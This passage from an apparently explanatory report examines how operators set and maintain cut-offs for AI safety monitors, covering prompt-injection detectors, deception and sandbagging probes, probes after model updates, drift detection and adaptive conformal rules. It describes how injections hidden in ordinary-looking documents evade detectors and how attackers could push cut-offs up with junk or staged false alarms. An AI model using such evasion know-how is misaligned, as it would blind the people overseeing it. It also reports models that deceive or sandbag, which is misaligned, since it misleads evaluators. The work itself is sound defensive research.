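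| Detector | AUROC | Harmless documents flagged, original cut-off | Attacks missed, original cut-off | Attacks missed after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

The original cut-offs were too low for these documents, so all three detectors exceeded the 1% false-alarm budget, and they still missed most attacks. Raising the cut-offs to correct the false alarms left almost no attacks above them, because the detectors did not reliably rank attacks above harmless documents. The ProtectAI detector even flagged 40% of harmless documents but only 31% of hijacked ones.

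Biswas also tried setting cut-offs from harmless prompts in a jailbreak data set and from harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Biswas describes the original cut-offs as the most charitable choice because they missed the fewest hijacking attacks, but they did so only because they were not set to keep false positives on these documents within the budget.

The detectors failed because they reacted to harmful wording rather than to instructions that didn't belong. Biswas showed this for the ProtectAI detector by surrounding harmless-sounding instructions with 600 characters of other text. The average score was 0.600 when this text was meaningless padding and 0.007 when it was a coherent document. The document's normal appearance, rather than the added length, therefore hid the attack.

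On attacks that inserted scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard did better, with an AUROC of 0.894. At the original cut-off it missed 22% of these attacks but flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. After the reset it missed 68%. The detector would still be of some use with a correctly placed cut-off, but the original figures made it look much better than it was.

A standard calibration test would not have revealed the problem. The larger Prompt Guard's expected calibration error on the scam and misinformation data was 6.2%, lower than that of many guard models. But only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so the average mostly reflected the harmless ones. On the attacks alone, the error was 90.7%, because the detector gave them an average score of about 0.09 when a perfect detector would have given them 1.

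A second check for doubtful cases wouldn't have solved it either, because the missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, below almost any range that would count as doubtful. Many of the missed attacks were also real threats. About 41% of the injections worked on a small Qwen model, and there was no sign that the missed ones worked less often than the detected ones.

A change of data can also lower the miss rate. The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of standalone jailbreak prompts, compared with 53% to 84% of the attacks in the data set used to set the original cut-offs. But both versions of Prompt Guard flagged over 16% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak set.

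### A judge whose cut-off was too high

Biswas also prompted the language model Qwen2.5-7B to act as a detector and set its cut-off in the same way. The detector missed 80.5% of the hijacking attacks, even though its AUROC was 0.909. Biswas concludes that the ranking was intact and only the cut-off was wrong.

The cut-off was too high, because the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of the 1% allowed. But Biswas compared reset cut-offs only for the other three detectors. If the judge's scores followed normal curves with equal spread, then with an AUROC of 0.909, lowering the cut-off to give an FPR of 1% would raise the TPR from about 20% to about 33%, still leaving most attacks undetected. The actual figure could be lower or higher, as the SAA results show, so an operator would have to measure it.

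All the attacks in this comparison used documents from a single collection. Most of the documents were very short, and the instruction always came at the end. Longer documents from another source might give different results.

### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

The deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranked responses well in their original scenarios, where the doubts were mostly about the cut-off. In later tests with other kinds of deception, the ranking itself often failed, which is a more serious problem.

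Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the same type of probe on Gemma 2 9B, using simple facts that were each paired with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on ten data sets with different types of deception. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, but ranged from 0.984, in a game where the model was told to lie, to 0.374, on questions that pressured the model to lie. At 0.374, honest answers usually score higher than lies, so no cut-off can make the probe useful.

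The model's activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies, but the original probe had learned features that didn't carry over. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each data set, it had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest of that data set in nine cases out of ten.

Across 2,000 probes, the topic of the training facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for specific types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best of these probes for each data set had an average AUROC of 0.797. This figure is somewhat inflated because they picked each probe by its results on the test data. A single probe chosen in advance reached only 0.721.

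In a similar result on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC was 0.95 on the types of lies used in training but about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. If scores for lies and honest answers followed normal curves of equal spread, the TPR at an FPR of 1% would fall from 50% to between 6% and 9%. Resetting the cut-off would keep false alarms within the limit, but it couldn't also restore the TPR.

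A change in writing style can reduce a deception probe's accuracy as much as a new kind of lie can. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3. Their AUROCs were at least 0.998 on ordinary text. Kumar then tested them on eight other styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. The average AUROC fell to 0.485 for the largest model, which is no better than guessing, and to 0.759 for a smaller one.

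To address this ranking failure, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data. The probes then had AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. More varied training examples therefore improved the ranking, which moving a cut-off cannot do. However, the deceptive examples in this study came mainly from instructions to deceive, so the probes may partly detect those instructions, and the result may not hold for a model that deceives for its own reasons.

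Sometimes a change in the test data shows that a probe never detected deception. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Their probes caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. The probes had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could even separate honest texts by two different models. Lowering the cut-off might have caught more than 2%, but only by flagging honest texts too, because the score didn't measure deception.

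### A sepsis alarm before and during the pandemic

Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that gives patients a continuous score for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it to alert staff when a patient's score is high.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of these patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of sepsis patients, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. The low AUROC means the model ranked patients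 poorly, so a better cut-off alone would not have fixed the problem.

The figures differed from Epic's largely because the Michigan researchers defined a correct prediction differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official quality measures and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. They were testing whether the model could find sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed, which is harder but much more useful.

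Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alarms before and after the patient population changed with each health system's first COVID-19 case. They used a fixed cut-off of 6 and counted at most one alarm per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alarms per day | Share of patients with an alarm |
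|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alarms rose by 43% in six weeks while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alarms, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But having fewer healthy patients can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the absent patients had set off alarms, the share of patients with an alarm would have risen only from 9% to 14%. The other 410 alarms a day must have come from an increase in the number of patients with high scores.

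These alarms could have been false, if COVID-19 made patients without sepsis resemble patients with it, or correct, if more patients had sepsis. The first would be a rise in the scores of harmless cases and the second a rise in the base rate, and they call for opposite changes to the cut-off. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts how much each contributed. They note that even correct alarms can be a burden when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19.

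In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found, for each system, the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off for a TPR of 60% | FPR | Share of visits with sepsis | Precision |
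|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version ranks patients much better than the old one, but the same score can indicate different levels of risk at different health systems. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Each health system had tuned its own version, so the cut-offs reflect differences between the versions as well as between the patients.

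The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate. Oregon's FPR is twice as high as Emory's, yet about a quarter of alarms are correct in both places, because sepsis is almost twice as common among Oregon's patients. MetroHealth has the best AUROC and the lowest FPR, but only a fifth of its alarms are correct, because few of its patients develop sepsis.

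## Keeping a cut-off valid when the model or the traffic changes

Developers often fine-tune a model after release or compress it to run more cheaply. A probe takes the model's activations as input, so an update can change every score even if users send the same messages. The operator then must check whether the old cut-off still gives the same error rates, usually with very few labelled cases from the updated system.

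### Probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models in twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the updated models. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of additional weights.

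Each case in the study combined one model, one monitoring task, one update, one layer and one training run. After quantization, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases. It fell by that much in 43% of cases after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and in 54% after LoRA on a quantized model. AUROC ended below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuned cases, but in none of the 840 quantized ones.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. The table pools all twelve updates.

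| Monitoring task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | 8% |

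The high-stakes probe lost little AUROC but more TPR than any other probe. The running example has the same pattern. If an update lowered the mean harmful score from 2.5 to 2.0, AUROC would fall from 0.96 to 0.92, which Duan's study would not count as a large drop. TPR at a 1% FPR would fall from 57% to 37%.

A third of the cases involved quantization, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger than the table suggests. The TPR figures are rough because most test sets had only about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% FPR allows only one false alarm. The figures also assume a cut-off that gives a 1% FPR on the updated model. An operator who kept the old cut-off could also see a very different FPR.

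### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan found that most of the information the old probe had stopped detecting was still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the relevant pattern to where the old probe no longer detected it.

This suggests a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ that turns the new model's activations $\phi'(x)$ on each text $x$ into approximations of the old ones. The operator then applies the unchanged probe $h$ to the mapped activations to get the score $h(A\phi'(x))$. In a test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired them all.

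The standard for a repair was lenient: a probe had to recover only half of the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. Typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Duan measured the repair in AUROC, so an operator would still have to check the TPR at a strict budget and set the cut-off again. The operator also needs to keep a copy of the old model.

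The earlier *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. It simulated model updates by adding random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. The AUROC of a toxic-comment classifier fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence might have noticed little.

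Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as a turn of about one degree. But a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up, by their formula for random noise, to about 60% of the embedding's length, or a turn of roughly 31 degrees. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Random noise destroys information, whereas Duan's fine-tuning mostly moved it to a different direction. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), further training turned the direction associated with harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, and probes from the original models still had a similar AUROC. The warning about confidence still holds, because a classifier can be confidently wrong after any kind of change.

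### How examinations carry a pass mark to a new test

Examination boards have a similar problem every year. They write new questions so that candidates can't memorize the old ones, but the new version of the test may be harder or easier than the last. Equating is the statistical adjustment that makes scores on the two versions comparable.

Suppose the pass mark was 60 last year, when candidates averaged 70, and this year's candidates average 65. The test may be harder, the candidates may be weaker, or both. To tell these apart, the board puts the same 20 questions, called anchor items, in both years' tests. If both groups average 14 out of 20 on the anchor items, they are about equally able, so the new test is about 5 points harder and the pass mark should fall to 55. If this year's group does worse on the anchor items, part of the drop comes from weaker candidates and the pass mark should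 fall by less.

Lowering the pass mark by the difference in averages is called mean equating. Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of comparable candidates, the new pass mark is

$$c_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(c_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{old}}).$$

If last year's standard deviation was 10, the old pass mark of 60 was one standard deviation below the average. If this year's is 12, the equivalent pass mark is one standard deviation below this year's average of 65, which is $65-12=53$. Equipercentile equating makes no assumption about the shape of the two distributions. If 16% of comparable candidates scored below 60 on the old test, the new pass mark is the score that 16% fall below on the new test.

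### Rescoring a fixed set of transcripts

An operator can do the same with a fixed set of transcripts, rescoring them after each update and moving the cut-off to the matching point on the new scale. This is easier than equating two examinations, where candidates who take both may get tired or remember questions from the first.

In the running example, suppose an update turns every score $x$ into $0.4+1.2x$. Harmless scores now have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. At the old cut-off of 2.33, the FPR rises to 5.4% and the TPR to 81%. The formula gives a new cut-off of $0.4+1.2\times 2.33\approx 3.19$, which restores the original rates of 1% and 57%.

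Scoring the same transcripts before and after the update makes the new cut-off much more precise. If old and new scores follow normal curves and have a correlation of 0.9, a set of 1,000 harmless transcripts gives the new cut-off to within about 0.035 standard deviations. An error of that size would change a 1% FPR by about a tenth of a percentage point. With a separate random sample for each version, the error would be about two and a half times as large. Matching percentiles is safer when the curves change shape, but only about ten of 1,000 harmless transcripts score above a 1% cut-off, so the new cut-off depends almost entirely on those ten.

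Moving the cut-off doesn't change how the scores rank transcripts. If the update also brings harmful scores closer to harmless ones, as in the example where TPR fell to 37%, matching harmless transcripts keeps the FPR at 1% but doesn't prevent the extra misses. The set should therefore include known attacks, so the operator can check whether the TPR has changed at the new cut-off. If it has fallen, the operator can try Duan's realignment first and equate afterwards.

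The transcripts must also contain the same text before and after the update, including the model's replies. Suppose an operator had the new model write fresh replies to the same prompts, then set the cut-off for a deception probe by matching percentiles. If the new model deceived people more often, its scores would rise correctly, but the operator would raise the cut-off to match and hide the increase in deception. Anchor items prevent the same mistake in examinations, where a board could confuse a harder test with weaker candidates. Fixed text prevents it here, but doesn't capture changes in how the new model writes. Its replies in use may be longer or worded differently, which can also change the FPR.

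The set of transcripts becomes less useful over time. If a developer trains the monitor on them, their scores no longer resemble those of new cases. Old transcripts may also include none of the tasks people now use the model for. An operator can replace some of the transcripts at each update, but then the errors accumulate. If the operator replaced the whole set each time, ten updates would increase the error from 0.035 to about 0.11 standard deviations.

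None of the monitor studies discussed so far tested equating. Equating can restore both error rates only if fine-tuning changes the model's scores on harmless and harmful text by the same rule, and it is unclear how often that happens.

### Noticing a change in traffic without labels

An operator can watch for changes in traffic without labels by comparing recent scores with older ones. Rescoring old transcripts can't reveal these changes because it includes no new traffic.

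Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a simple method on four safety classifiers. The detector takes the latest 100 or 200 scores and calculates, for every possible cut-off, how much the share of scores below it differs from the share in a fixed reference sample. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|.$$

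An alarm goes off if $D$ exceeds a limit. Leong set the limit by running 50 streams of unchanged traffic through the detector, recording the largest $D$ in each and taking the 97th percentile.

Each of the 800 test streams switched at a known point from harmless prompts to a different kind of text, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 86.8% of the runs, the detector raised an alarm after the switch and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100, the alarm came after 40 prompts on average. The detector never missed a switch, and all its failures were alarms that came too early or on unchanged traffic.

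This was an easy case because the prompts were harmless before the switch and mostly harmful after it. In further tests on one classifier, the detector caught the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic was of the new kind. Another method, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, caught a change affecting 4% of simulated traffic after about 930 prompts.

Misuse is usually far rarer than 4%. In the running example, a tenfold increase in harm, from 0.01% to 0.1%, creates a maximum difference of only about 0.0007, which takes several million cases to distinguish from chance. A rise of 0.5 in all harmless scores creates a difference of about 0.20, which shows up within 1,000 cases. The detector therefore works well for changes that flood reviewers with false alarms but poorly for increases in rare harm.

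Successful attacks are even harder to detect this way. Leong streamed 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, and the detector watching that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks scored like harmless text. Comparing two classifiers worked better. When one classifier scored 49 attacked prompts as safe, a second classifier that the attacks didn't target disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37 of them. But when the attacker could optimise against two related classifiers at once, 11 of 20 prompts got safe scores from both, though some had low scores from the start.

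Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also set off the detector. Leong set the detector's limit using one collection of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that also included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore build the reference sample from the full range of real use, and may need to update it as usage changes. If the sample updates itself continually, however, a slow enough change will never look large.

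### When the repair or the monitor fails silently

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt without new labels. It kept 300 labelled examples from before the change and gave more weight to those that most resembled the new traffic. It set the weights by training a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones by their embeddings.

For three of the four safety classifiers, this second classifier separated old texts from new ones perfectly. Every old example was therefore scored as equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight. This left the old cut-off practically unchanged, and there was no sign of a problem.

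An operator can detect this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. It equals 300 when all the weights are equal. A high value here means that the system reweighted nothing, although it normally means that plenty of data went into an estimate.

Leong improved the results by compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers, which made perfect separation impossible. The target was for the system's set of plausible labels to include the correct one 90% of the time. On published jailbreaks, the actual rate rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for the guard model Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, the theory behind reweighting assumes that similar texts keep the same labels, and in this test the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. The test shows that compression lets the weights vary again, but not that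 reweighted harmless examples can replace missing harmful ones.

A prompted monitor can also fail without an error message. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this counts towards the response's token limit. Leong asked three such models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate prompts from 0 to 1. None of them returned a score for any of 100 prompts when the limit was 16 tokens, but they separated harmful and harmless prompts perfectly or almost perfectly when it was 500.

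Leong's software had given each empty answer a score of 1.0, so these monitors at first seemed to flag everything as dangerous. If more than 1% of harmless cases get this default score, they tie at the top of the scale, and any cut-off that flags anything will exceed a 1% false-alarm limit. A default of 0 would be worse, because every attack that got an empty answer would pass.

Harmful prompts can also be more likely than harmless ones to get an empty answer. To complete half of its answers, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 tokens for harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At a limit of 80 tokens, it scored nearly all the harmless prompts but only 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer and stranger, so the difference may have little to do with harm. An operator who tested the limit only on harmless prompts would still miss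 the problem. It is safer to record an empty answer as a failure, run the monitor again with a higher limit, and track how often this happens.

### Resetting the cut-off

The right way to reset the cut-off depends on what changed. The table applies four rules to the running example. Each cell gives the FPR, then the TPR.

| Rule | Model update raises all scores by 0.5 | Harmless scores alone rise by 0.5 | Harmful cases rise to 2% of traffic | Mean harmful score falls to 1.0 |
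|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cut-off at 2.33 | 3.4%, 75% | 3.4%, 57% | 1%, 57% | 1%, 9% |
| Match a rescored set of old transcripts | 1%, 57% | 3.4%, 57% | 1%, 57% | 1%, 9% |
| Flag the top 1% of current traffic | 1%, 57% | 1%, 37% | 0.25%, 38% | 1%, 9% |
| Flag what exceeds the top 1% of a checked harmless sample | 1%, 57% | 1%, 37% | 1%, 57% | 1%, 9% |

No rule in the table helps when attackers find wording that lowers their scores. The operator then needs new attack examples and probably a better monitor.

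Flagging the top 1% of current traffic is tempting because it needs no labels and keeps the number of alarms constant. While harm is rare, it gives almost the same cut-off as a harmless sample. If harmful cases rise to 2% of traffic, the cut-off $c$ has to satisfy

$$0.98\,\bigl(1-\Phi(c)\bigr) + 0.02\,\bigl(1-\Phi(c-2.5)\bigr) = 0.01,$$

which gives about 2.81. TPR falls from 57% to 38%, so in a million cases the monitor misses about 3,800 more harmful ones than it would at the old cut-off. The monitor may even seem to have improved, since about three quarters of its alarms are now correct. The cost rule would have moved the cut-off in the opposite direction, because harm has become more common.

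Attackers could also exploit this rule. If they filled 0.5% of the traffic with junk that scores very high, the junk would use up half of the alarms. The cut-off would rise to about 2.57, and the monitor would catch 47% of harmful cases instead of 57%.

An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may still have to read only the top 1%. In that case, the score needed to reach the top 1% is worth tracking. A rise from 2.33 to 2.81 is a large and obvious warning, but it is useful only if the operator investigates it instead of just letting the system raise the cut-off automatically.

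Removing harmful cases from the sample before setting the cut-off fixes this. Reviewers only need to check the highest scores. With 10,000 recent cases, they can read down from the highest score until they have found 100 harmless ones. Even if 2% of the traffic is harmful, they would reach that point after about 210 cases, at a score close to the original cut-off of 2.33. A cut-off set from a smaller sample needs the same safety margin as any other cut-off set from a false-alarm budget.

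### What a labelled audit can measure

The checked sample can be used to control false alarms, but it can't show how many harmful cases the monitor misses. Someone has to label cases that raised no alarm to estimate that.

In the running example, one alarm in 180 is correct, so reviewers who read 1,000 alarms will find about five or six harmful cases. Of the 43 misses in a million cases, about 36 score between 1.0 and 2.33, along with about 149,000 harmless cases. Reviewers would have to read about 4,000 cases from this range to find one miss, and even more in a random sample of all traffic. For rare harms, an operator therefore has to estimate the TPR mainly from known attacks and hope that they resemble the real ones.

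When errors are more common, an automatic labeller can supplement a small number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on a question-answering model whose error rate passed the permitted level at step 280 of a gradual change. The method that combined human and automatic labels raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the comparison method, so most of the delay remained.

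Setting a separate cut-off for each group of cases leaves fewer labelled examples for each one. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) set a different cut-off for each kind of field in an AI agent's actions, such as a password or the recipient of a payment, to limit the share of fields of each kind in which an attacker's change gets through. With $n$ labelled examples of a kind of field, the lowest limit their method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$. They had 145 to 531 examples of fields such as recipients, depending on the model, which is enough for a limit of 1%. They had at most 22 for passwords and similar credentials, so they had to combine these with other rare, high-risk fields. If conditions change, they treat the guarantee as void until someone sets the cut-offs again on new examples.

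### Adjusting the cut-off after every case

Instead of resetting a cut-off from time to time, an operator can let each result move it slightly. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed such a method for forecasts. Conformal inference uses past errors to draw a range around a forecast that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency. If the true value should fall outside the range a share $\alpha$ of the time, the adaptive method updates its working error rate $\alpha_t$ by

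$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is the step size. After a miss the next range gets wider, and after a success it gets slightly narrower. Gibbs and Candès used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$ to forecast the volatility of share prices. The method kept its error rate close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

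For a monitor, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm budget, $\alpha_t$ is the share of harmless reference scores above the current cut-off, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a false alarm. With a 1% budget, one false alarm cancels the effect of 99 cases without one.

Whatever the data look like, the average error rate over the first $T$ cases, written $\bar{e}_T$, is certain to end up close to the target:

$$|\bar{e}_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

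But a step size that works for a target error rate of 10% is too large for a target of 1%. With $\gamma=0.005$, two false alarms in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 1% to 0.01%. In the running example, this raises the cut-off from 2.33 to 3.72 and lowers TPR from 57% to 11%, and $\alpha_t$ takes about 200 cases without a false alarm to recover. An attacker could exploit this by sending two harmless requests that trigger false alarms, then the harmful one.

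With $\gamma=0.0001$ the cut-off is much steadier, but the guarantee puts the average FPR within 0.1 percentage points of the budget only after about 10 million cases, instead of 200,000. In theory, the best step size depends on how quickly the right cut-off changes, which the operator doesn't know. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also points out that much of the original theory assumes a fixed reference distribution, although after a shift the most recent data should be the reference.

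The method requires the true outcome after every forecast. A share-price forecast can be checked the next day, but an operator doesn't find out whether a request that raised no alarm was harmful. This matters less for a false-alarm budget, because a case without an alarm can't be a false alarm. If reviewers read every alarm, the operator knows almost everything the rule requires. Correct alarms don't count as errors, so an increase in harmful requests wouldn't raise the cut-off, whereas it would if the monitor always flagged the top 1%. The rule can't control misses in this way, because nobody reads the requests that raised no alarm.

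If reviewers can label only a random share of cases, the operator can compensate by moving the cut-off further for each labelled case. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version of the update that divides the step by the chance of getting a label. When reviewers label one case in 100, each labelled case moves the cut-off 100 times as far. The cut-off still moves by the right amount on average, but it fluctuates much more.

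Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, studied a stricter setting in which the system never learns whether its own decisions were right. It learns a case's label only when it hands the case to a human or a stronger model instead of deciding alone. That label shows how every possible cut-off would have done on the case, so the system can gradually favour the cut-offs that do best.

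They tested this on prompts from 14 categories, one safe and 13 harmful. A small classifier trained only on plainly worded prompts classified 79% of such prompts correctly, but only 59% of prompts rewritten to get past safeguards. For each prompt, the system output a set of categories meant to include the right one. It requested labels for about 5% of prompts, and its sets were only slightly larger than those of Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method, which received every label.

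The share of cases that need labels falls as traffic grows, to 1% for a million cases. With the 32 possible cut-offs that Skalse and colleagues used in that comparison, the guaranteed accuracy over a million cases is still 4.7 percentage points below the operator's chosen value, a gap too large for a false-alarm limit of 1%. The guarantee also covers the average over all cases, which hides misses when harm is rare, so an operator would need separate guarantees for harmful and harmless cases. It also assumes that attackers choose their requests in advance, but real attackers can adapt each request to how the system handled the last one.
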